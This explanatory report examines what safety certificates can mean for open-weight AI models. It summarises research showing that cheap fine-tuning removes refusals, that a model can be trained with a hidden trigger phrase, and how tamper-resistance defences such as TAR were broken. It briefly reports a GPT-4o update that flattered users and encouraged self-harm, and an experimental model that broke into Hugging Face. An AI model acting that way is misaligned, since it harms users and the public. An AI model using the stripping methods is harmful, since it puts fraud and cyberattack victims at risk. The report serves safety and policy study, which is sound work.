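# What a safety certificate can mean for AI model weights that anyone may fine-tune

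## What a safety certificate states, and what releasing the weights changes

A safety certificate for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an assessor's statement that a named object met a named standard, under stated conditions and for a stated time. The EnergyStar label on a refrigerator and the CE mark on goods in European shops are statements of the same kind. Certification is harder for an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download such a model, run it and train it further, and further training can remove the behaviour that the assessor tested.

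Suppose a laboratory sends a chat model 500 harmful requests and the model declines 490 of them. The standard requires the model to decline 95 percent, so a certifier issues a certificate. At noon the developer uploads the weights to a public site. By evening a user has downloaded them, fine-tuned them at low cost on examples of answering harmful requests, and uploaded the result under a new name. The laboratory made no mistake, and the certificate is still true of the file it tested. It does not cover the user's file, even though that file was made from the tested one and has almost the same abilities.

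A close real counterpart is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and sent the model 30 requests for help with clearly malicious hacking. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. CAISI still warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. It described its results as a lower bound because it had tested only how easily users could misuse the model through prompts.

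### The five parts of a certificate

Every certificate has an object, a property, test conditions, an issuer and a period of validity. All five appear in *Certificate* (2026), which the Viennese certification firm CIS issued to Semantic Web Company and Ontotext. The object is their AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures by which they run their AI work. The property is accordance with ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the international standard for such systems. For the test conditions, CIS refers to a dated "Statement of Applicability", which lists the parts of the standard that an organisation applies. The certificate's period of validity runs from 14 April 2026 to 13 April 2029, but CIS documents current validity only on its website, so a printed copy is not enough to confirm that the certificate is still valid.

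Monday's certificate has the same three parts. Its object is one model file, its property is a refusal rate of at least 95 percent on a given set of requests, and its conditions are that the requests arrived as ordinary prompts and that nobody altered the weights.

An accurate certificate can still miss the danger if the property it covers is too narrow. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to work step by step towards an attack on a known flaw in browser software, and it never refused. A certificate for "refuses malicious cyber requests" might have been correct on the 30 requests and uninformative about those ten tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar example in its primer on conformity assessment. A standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord, and not its heating element, cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

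The period of validity also works differently for a file than for a company. Staff leave and procedures lapse, which is a good reason to limit a company's certificate to three years. A file doesn't change, but the test becomes outdated as people find new ways to get harmful help from the same weights. For a file, the expiry date therefore matters less than the validity condition, a fact that must stay true for the certificate to keep applying. In Monday's case, the condition is that the weights are unchanged.

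People often use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" as if they were one activity. NIST, following the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), separates them:

- Testing, which AI researchers usually call evaluation, determines some characteristic of an object and ends in data.
- An audit is a systematic, independent and documented examination of records and other facts against stated requirements.
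- Certification comes after either of these. An organisation independent of the manufacturer reviews the evidence, decides that the object fulfils the requirements, and issues a statement to that effect.

When the manufacturer issues the statement itself, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 without setting a pass mark or certifying anything.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, explain why anyone would turn evidence into a certificate. A developer knows far more about its product than a buyer does, which economists call information asymmetry, and a certificate passes some of that knowledge to outsiders. Some attributes, such as fairness, show up only over many observations. Outsiders cannot observe others at all, such as how thoroughly the developer tested a system, and the paper calls these "Potemkin attributes".

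Once a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can test the model themselves, as CAISI did, though they still cannot see how the developer trained it. The developer and the assessor can no longer see what other people do with their copies. An assessor can tell a buyer about the developer's past work, but not about modifications that other people will make later.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

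A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers using its weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary memory stick.

Training sets the weights by small corrections. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the text that the trainer wants, and computes a number L, the loss, which is high when the model gave the wanted text a low probability. It then moves each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

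w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w, and η is a small step size. Initial training repeats this correction over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a trained model with a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve it at legal drafting or at a language with little written material.

Refusal training is one use of fine-tuning. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse. Developers may also reward the model for declining. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate component. Further fine-tuning that replaces the refusals with compliant answers shifts those weights back toward compliance.

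LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W, fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then calculates with W + BA. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, only 65,536 numbers need training, one for every 256 in W. The user can keep B and A in a small separate file, called an adapter, and load it with the original weights, or can add BA to W once and save a new full-size file.

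### Identifying a model by its file

An assessor can identify a certified model file by its cryptographic hash. A name isn't enough, since anyone can give any name to a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even the last binary digit of one weight flips about half of the bits. Nobody has a practical method for building a different file with the same hash. A user can therefore compare the hash of a downloaded copy with the one on the certificate to check whether it is the file the laboratory tested.

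The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the same method. Its documentation form has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or the service's web address if it does not.

A developer can also sign a model by encoding its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file came from that developer and that nobody has altered it since. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes signing as a foundation for checking where models come from. A valid signature establishes a model's origin but not its safety, since developers can sign dangerous models too.

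A hash shows whether two sets of weights are identical, but not how similar they are. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 compressed from 16 bits per weight to 8, because Z.ai itself appeared to serve that version. To check that compression had not noticeably degraded the model, CAISI reproduced two of the developer's own benchmark results. The two versions perform alike but have different hashes, so a certificate tied to one would not cover the other without a further rule.

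With LoRA, a user can load a small adapter beside the certified file, and the file's hash will still match even if the running model no longer refuses harmful requests. The condition "the weights are unchanged" must therefore cover everything the computer loads to run the model, not only the main file.

### What open release changes

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful use. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, while filters that screen requests and answers, and staff or software that watch for abuse, work outside the weights, on the developer's servers. When Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, it listed safeguards of both kinds: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (Baptista and Chen, August 2026). Only the training is part of the weights, so whoever runs a downloaded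 copy decides whether to screen or monitor anything. Even when the developer supplies filters with the model, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that disabling them is trivial.

Released weights retain the model's safety training, but anyone who has the weights can change them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that users can remove safeguards much more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps.

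Releasing the weights also means the developer can no longer recall the model. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines. Hosting sites can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse but a weak one against a determined person who has a copy or knows where to find one.

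NIST names three circumstances in which a supplier's own declaration generally serves in place of independent certification: low risk from a faulty product, suitable penalties for selling one, and a working way to remove faulty products from the market. Open weights have no such removal mechanism, so the case for relying on the developer's own declaration has to rest on low risk or on penalties.

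Developers also cannot monitor how people use an open-weight model. A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, a series of people, often in several countries, may each modify and republish it. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to determine who is accountable for a harm. There is no central register of these modified models, called derivatives, for an assessor to consult.

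The same freedom has legitimate uses, and a refusal is not always the safe outcome. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the platform's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

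Some closed models also allow fine-tuning, on the company's terms. Bengio and colleagues list this as a separate level of access and give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The customer sends training examples to the company, which trains the model and lets the customer use it through the company's service without holding its weights. This arrangement does not make refusal training more robust. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies that weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning used such services. But the company knows that the model has changed. It can inspect the training examples, keep its filters in place, and test or delete the new version. An assessor could sensibly require a company to retest every fine-tuned version before serving it. For an open-weight model, the same requirement would bind only the original developer, who is not doing the fine-tuning.

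### What an assessor can certify

An assessor of an open-weight model's safety can certify one of three things. A process certificate covers how a developer builds, tests and releases its models. An artifact certificate covers one exact model file. A deployer certificate covers an organisation's running system, including the model version, filters and monitoring it uses. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, gave Hall a reason to look at the running system: "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model."

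Cihon and colleagues describe two ways in which a certification programme can fail. In symbol–substance decoupling, the certificate misdescribes what it certifies and so can reward appearance over substance. This happens if the user in Monday's story displays the original certificate beside the modified file. In means–ends decoupling, applicants meet the criteria but the programme fails to achieve its purpose. If Monday's refusal test was meant to keep harmful help away from the public, an honest laboratory and an honest developer can satisfy it completely and the help is still available by evening. The paper's main remedies for inaccurate certificates are continuous assessment and independent assessors who gather their own evidence. Both suit a company or a running service, but reassessing the original file every month would show only that the file has not changed.

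A certificate can also be accurate while its readers mistake what it covers. IBM's product page, *Granite*, advertises a family of open-weight models as "ISO certified", but a footnote explains that the certification is for the AI management system of the Granite language models. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report that the certification body Schellman audited that system in under three months and found no departures from the standard. In IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, Kate Soule of IBM hoped that an "ISO-certified open-source model" would lead businesses to trust that the models carry the guarantees of IBM's other products. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* described the models themselves as "ISO 42001 certified".

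IBM's licence lets anyone modify Granite. Schellman certified IBM's way of working, so the certificate would remain valid even if a user trained the refusals out of a Granite model. A buyer who looked up the certificate's number in Schellman's directory would find nothing about that user's copy.

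## Experiments on removing refusals by fine-tuning

In October 2023 three research groups reported that a small amount of fine-tuning removes most of a chat model's refusals. Each group took models that already refused harmful requests, trained them on such requests paired with compliant answers, and compared the models before and after. The groups used different test questions and scored the answers differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

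### The first experiments, in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights. The team assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the team reported the share of answers with the worst grade as the harmfulness rate.

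Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent and cost less than $0.20. For Llama, ten examples raised the rate from 0.3 to 50 percent in five training steps, each of which updates the weights once. With 100 examples it reached 80 percent.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations, using 100 examples and no more than an hour on a graphics processor (GPU). They then tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which they had kept out of the training examples. The models gave forbidden answers to between 0 and 25.5 percent of the questions before the training, and to between 98 and 99.5 percent after it. Llama-2-13B-Chat went from 0 to 99.5 percent, although Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make it safe. The training examples were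 all in English, yet the altered Llama model also gave forbidden answers to 98.5 percent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French. The training had evidently removed the models' general tendency to refuse, rather than just teaching them 100 answers.

The largest model in these early experiments was Llama 2-Chat 70B, the most capable open-weight model at its release. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned it for less than $200, including generating the training examples and renting one GPU. The original model refused 744 of their 783 harmful questions, or 95 percent, just enough to earn the imaginary certificate described earlier. The fine-tuned model refused five, or 0.6 percent. The team withheld its training data, exact method and altered weights, so the number of training examples is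 not public.

Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak prompt. On a second set of 520 requests, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35 to 55 percent when the prompt included the jailbreak. With the same jailbreak, the fine-tuned 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none. CAISI warned of this difference between prompting and fine-tuning after testing GLM-5.2 only through prompts.

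The altered models stayed about as capable as before. Yang and colleagues averaged each model's results on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading, and the largest fall in any model's average was one percentage point. The 70-billion-parameter model that Lermen's team altered scored 63 percent on a standard knowledge exam, and the original scored 62 percent.

The price soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the cost of removing refusals from Llama 3 at under $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter version, which takes five minutes of computing, and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version, which takes 45 minutes. It estimates that the same job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. Only one person has to do the work, because the result fits in an adapter under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

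*Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards of newer closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune.

### TamperBench

The early studies tried few training set-ups on each model. If a model had kept refusing, a reader could not have told whether it was robust or the researchers had picked poor settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for the settings that did the most damage.

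The experiments used 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Some were base models, which have had only initial training on text. Others were finished chat models, and five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

The team applied nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, to imitate an accident. Six use harmful examples: ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, LoRA, training in French, and three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model to respond to a jailbreak. The last changes the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights.

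For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning method, a search program ran 40 trials with different training settings. The team discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and reported the most harmful model from the remaining trials. Without this limit, the search could pick a model that complied with every request but was useless, as in one case where Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59 to 18 percent. The team did not run this search for the activation method, because each run took seven to eight times as much computing.

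The harmfulness score, called StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. A grading model records whether an answer is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is, and combines the three. The tested model's score therefore reflects both how often it complied and how specific and convincing its answers were, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that it complied with 80 percent of the requests.

Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the tampering that affected it most. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90, though not all of them were safe to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone had altered it. The most effective method, a form of jailbreak-tuning, averaged 0.84 across the models. Plain LoRA training on harmful examples averaged 0.81, so someone with no special knowledge of attacks could do almost as well.

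The main search covered models of up to 8 billion weights. In a smaller test with 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, against 1,350 in the main search, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86. The 8-billion-weight models from the same families had scored 0.83 and 0.81 with the same kind of training. The comparison is rough because the amount of data and number of trials differed, but it gives no sign that larger models resist this fine-tuning better. Two models are weak evidence, and the largest open-weight models are many times bigger than either.

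A low score can also mean that a model is incompetent. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, although the two refused about equally often. The smaller model's harmful answers were vaguer and less persuasive. Even a high-scoring answer can be wrong, because the score measures how specific and convincing it is, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work. The scores show that the models comply, but separate tests are needed to measure the safety gap, which is the amount of dangerous ability that this compliance releases.

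The score also depends on the grader. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second automatic grader, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious tampering was 0.76 instead of 0.85. A standard that set a limit on this score would have to name both the grader and the questions.

### Models with added defences

The five defended models in the main search were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, published by the researchers who had designed the defences. None of them withstood tampering. The version with CRL had a worst score of 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. The version with TAR did better, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but even before any tampering it scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model.

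Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences into three 8-billion-parameter models themselves, using the settings the defences' designers recommended. On two of the three models, four of the defences left the average harmfulness score under malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40 percent to below 10 percent, and the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

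Several of these defences had been designed to resist a weaker attacker, so the team also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful training data. They adjusted the settings of two defences to resist exactly this attack. Booster then lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength attack, every model with these adjusted defences scored 0.82 or higher.

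An assessor could truthfully certify that the defended Qwen model resists 64 steps of training on data that is 2 percent harmful. That certificate might be useful to a company that fine-tunes the model on customer records containing a little harmful material. It would not protect against someone who trains the model on a larger share of harmful data, and an unqualified claim that the model "resists fine-tuning" would be false.

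Judgements about particular defences can also change quickly. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* called Triplet a leading defence. In the later version, which calls it CRL, it made almost no difference to malicious tampering. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain said that defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe once anyone can modify it. He also called for governments to assess more rigorously the models they buy.

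### Accidental loss through harmless training

People who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes can weaken its refusals without meaning to. In a 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and one pass through Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from under 1 percent to 16.1 percent with Alpaca and 12.1 percent with Dolly, even though the team used the officially recommended training settings.

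TamperBench found the same effect with text from books. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of training and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. Because the search kept the most harmful of 40 trials, 0.35 is close to the worst result an innocent user would get with that data, and a typical user would probably get a less harmful model.

A study that did not search for bad outcomes gives a better idea of how often harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which was their threshold for weakened refusal.

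The effect of fine-tuning on refusal depended mostly on the kind of data. Training on three of the five datasets, which contained general instructions and answers and included Alpaca and Dolly, weakened refusal in 81 of 90 versions. Training on the other two, which contained school mathematics problems and medical exam questions, weakened it in 3 of 48. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7 percent of the harmful requests. It complied with between 34 and 59 percent after LoRA training on general instructions, and with no more than 1.4 percent after LoRA training on the mathematics or medical data. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the original model and the version trained on mathematics both refused to give instructions for robbing a bank, while the version trained on Alpaca began to draw up a plan.

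The evidence does not support a list of training data types that an assessor could treat as safe. The same mathematics problems that did not weaken Llama's refusals raised compliance in another model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on that mathematics dataset in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that kept its refusals in the other study. The two studies may have differed in their training settings or in how they scored the answers.

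An assessor also cannot approve a training recipe once and rely on it afterwards. Cao and colleagues did each training run three times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Compliance typically differed by 5 points between the three runs and in one case by 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs counted as weakened and others did not, which only a test of the finished models could have shown.

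Accidental and malicious loss of refusals threaten different people who rely on a certificate. Accidental loss harms the organisation that adapts a certified model for its own product, and that organisation's customers. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer of a fine-tuning service who turns a safe model into an educational chatbot for high school students and does not notice that it may now produce harmful material. Such an organisation wants the refusals to work, so it has good reason to repeat the refusal test after fine-tuning. It can also mix examples of refusals into its training data. When Qi and colleagues did this with the Alpaca dataset in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was about 20 percent, compared with 31.8 percent without the added examples. The rate before fine-tuning had been 5.5 percent, so the retest would still be necessary.

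Malicious removal of refusals harms outsiders, such as victims of fraud or cyberattacks, and undermines any authority that relies on the certificate to protect the public. The person who removes the refusals already knows they are gone, so has no reason to retest or report anything. If five training steps are enough to remove them, a legal duty that applies only above some amount of computing would not cover this person.

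A buyer can also download a model that someone has maliciously altered but that still seems safe. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The altered model's harmfulness rate on their ordinary test was 4.2 percent, close to the original's 1.8 percent, but adding the phrase raised it to 63.3 percent. Retesting a model is therefore a good check after fine-tuning it oneself, but a much weaker one when a stranger did the fine-tuning.

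### Why so little training is enough

Refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer stays in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to reverse that change.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a model writes its answer one token at a time. When Llama-2-7B-Chat received harmful requests, it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The team then had the base version of the model, which has had no refusal training, continue from the opening "I apologize, but I cannot". Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The base model had already learned from ordinary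 text how to continue a refusal, so refusal training only had to make it likely to start one.

To find out where in an answer refusal training has its effect, the team compared the refusal-trained model with the base model at each position k of a harmful answer:

D(k) = Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) is the probability that the refusal-trained model assigns to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability that the base model assigns to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Both models receive the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer. If their predictions are identical, D(k) is zero. The team found large values for the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that, which means that the two models continue a harmful answer similarly once it has begun.

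Fine-tuning removes refusals quickly because its largest corrections go to the opening of the answer, where refusal training made its changes. The loss for a training example is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the wanted answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token. If a refusal-trained model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and a later token a probability of 0.5, the first adds 6.9 to the loss and the later one adds 0.7. When the 2024 team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

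*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness of safety alignment to the way language models generate text. Each new token has to fit the text before it, so an answer that starts as a refusal tends to remain one, and training has little left to correct in later tokens.

If this account is right, a model that has stopped refusing should still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes. A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model, with weights chosen to make the sum high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had in the original models. This held for all 138 fine-tuned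 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests.

The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. There, the typical separation had shrunk to 38 percent of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal, but was still 87 percent in the others. The more a version complied with harmful requests, the smaller the separation. A probe shows only that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. The result was also less clear for requests from sources the team had not used to fit the probes. For those requests, the versions with weakened refusal kept 84 percent of the separation at the end of the request.

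Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar view by examining the weights. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, and the share of unsafe answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent, while accuracy on science questions fell by about 10 percent. They then measured how sensitive each part of the model was to small changes in its weights. For each example, they calculated g, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct response with respect to the weights. They averaged the matrix g·gᵀ over the examples and took its largest eigenvalue, which is high if a small change in the worst direction would greatly alter the response. In one set of weights in the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science answers. They also copied internal activations between the original and fine-tuned models, and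 found that the last layers controlled whether the model refused or complied.

Guo and colleagues also found that a few safety examples could restore the refusals, and that starting the model's answer with the opening words of a refusal halved the share of unsafe answers without changing the weights. They interpret both results as signs that the fine-tuned model has kept what it learned about safety. The second result is weaker evidence, because starting answers this way had the same effect on the 2024 team's base models, which had no refusal training.

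TamperBench covered only safeguards that work through refusal. It did not test models whose developers had kept dangerous material out of the initial training data to leave less knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover.

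## Experiments on safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

An assessor cannot promise that an open-weight model will keep refusing harmful requests after other people fine-tune it. A certificate could instead report the model's tamper resistance, which is how much of a specified kind of effort it takes to undo a safeguard inside the weights. That statement would stay true of the published file after people modified their copies, because it describes what happens when the weights are modified. Its value depends on how long any safeguard withstands tampering and whether testers can measure that reliably.

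Researchers have tried three ways to make safeguards harder to undo through fine-tuning. They have trained models against simulated attacks, removed dangerous knowledge from finished models, and kept that knowledge out of the training data.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), one of the defences that later failed in TamperBench. They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for about 500 steps. They excluded attackers who could pay a large share of the model's original training cost, since such attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

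TAR starts from a model in which a simpler safeguard already suppresses the dangerous knowledge. For their main experiments the team then ran 750 rounds of training, each with these steps:

1. Copy the current weights, w, and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. Call the attacked weights w′.
2. Calculate a penalty, R(w′), which is high if the attacked copy predicts hazardous text with confidence.
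3. Calculate a second penalty, K(w), which is high if the defended model has become worse at harmless text or now processes it differently.
4. Discard the copy and adjust the original weights to lower both penalties.

The adjustment in step 4 is

w ← w − η · [ a · ∇R(w′) + b · ∇K(w) ]

where ∇ stands for the rates of change with respect to all the weights, η is the step size, and a and b set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biology the team used a = 4 and b = 1. An exact calculation would trace how each starting weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible. TAR uses a shortcut: it works out which changes would have made the attacked copy less dangerous and applies them to the original weights.

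The results depended heavily on R. When the team rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few steps, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. Rewarding evenly spread predictions on hazardous text hindered the attacker through all 64 steps.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a public multiple-choice exam on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Its questions cover expert knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and guessing scores 25 percent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5 percent on the biology part. With TAR it scored 28.1 percent, and it averaged 35.2 percent across 26 fine-tuning attacks. The best of the other methods averaged 61.3 percent across the same attacks. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam, with the biology-related subjects left out, from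 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR's protection against recovering dangerous knowledge was uneven when attackers used LoRA-style fine-tuning or learning rates (the step size η) unlike those in the simulated attacks.

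### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of text on everything else. The simplest method reverses the usual weight updates on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting that text. Ordinary training on the retain set protects its other abilities.

Other methods target the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, and TAR starts from a safeguard that works similarly. Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters to make those activations point at right angles to the original ones, which is meant to scramble what the later layers would have used.

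A low exam score after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer shows it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell the difference. If a model has lost some knowledge, fine-tuning it on text without that knowledge should not bring it back. A RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A TAR model largely recovered its score on the biology exam after fine-tuning on its own retain set, the text its designers had chosen as safe to keep. Both methods had evidently hidden the knowledge but left it in the weights, much as refusal training does.

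### Retests by other researchers

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks that the RepNoise and TAR papers had used to test their own defences. Using the published models and mostly the original code, they found that small changes reversed the results.

Chance affected the test results. The RepNoise code never shuffled the attacker's training examples, so every repetition of an attack gave the same result. With shuffling switched on, the most harmful of five runs at two of the learning rates was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model. TAR's designers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third reached about 45 percent on the biology exam. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and the best run of each scored above 60 percent. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best run. An attack that works in one run out of five has an 89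 percent chance of working at least once in ten.

Attacks also succeeded more consistently with a standard, widely used training program than with the designers' own code. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's strength to its effect on the first few steps of an attack, when the corrections became so large that they damaged the model. They avoided this by starting with a very small step size, increasing it over 100 steps instead of 30, and then gradually reducing it. With these changes, the attack worked reliably.

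The first published TAR model retained knowledge that plain-text exam questions did not reveal. It scored at chance level on those questions, but above 45 percent on the same questions in the chat format that Llama models normally receive. The designers released a second version without this weakness, but it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 4.8 percent on a test of school mathematics, against 74.4 percent for the original Llama model.

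The designers also summarised their results as an average over 28 attacks, which made the defence look stronger than it was. Only two of those attacks used LoRA, which broke the defence. An average is useful for questions about typical users, but someone who wants the dangerous knowledge will choose whichever attack works. According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. A later version, which cites their retest, claims resistance to hundreds.

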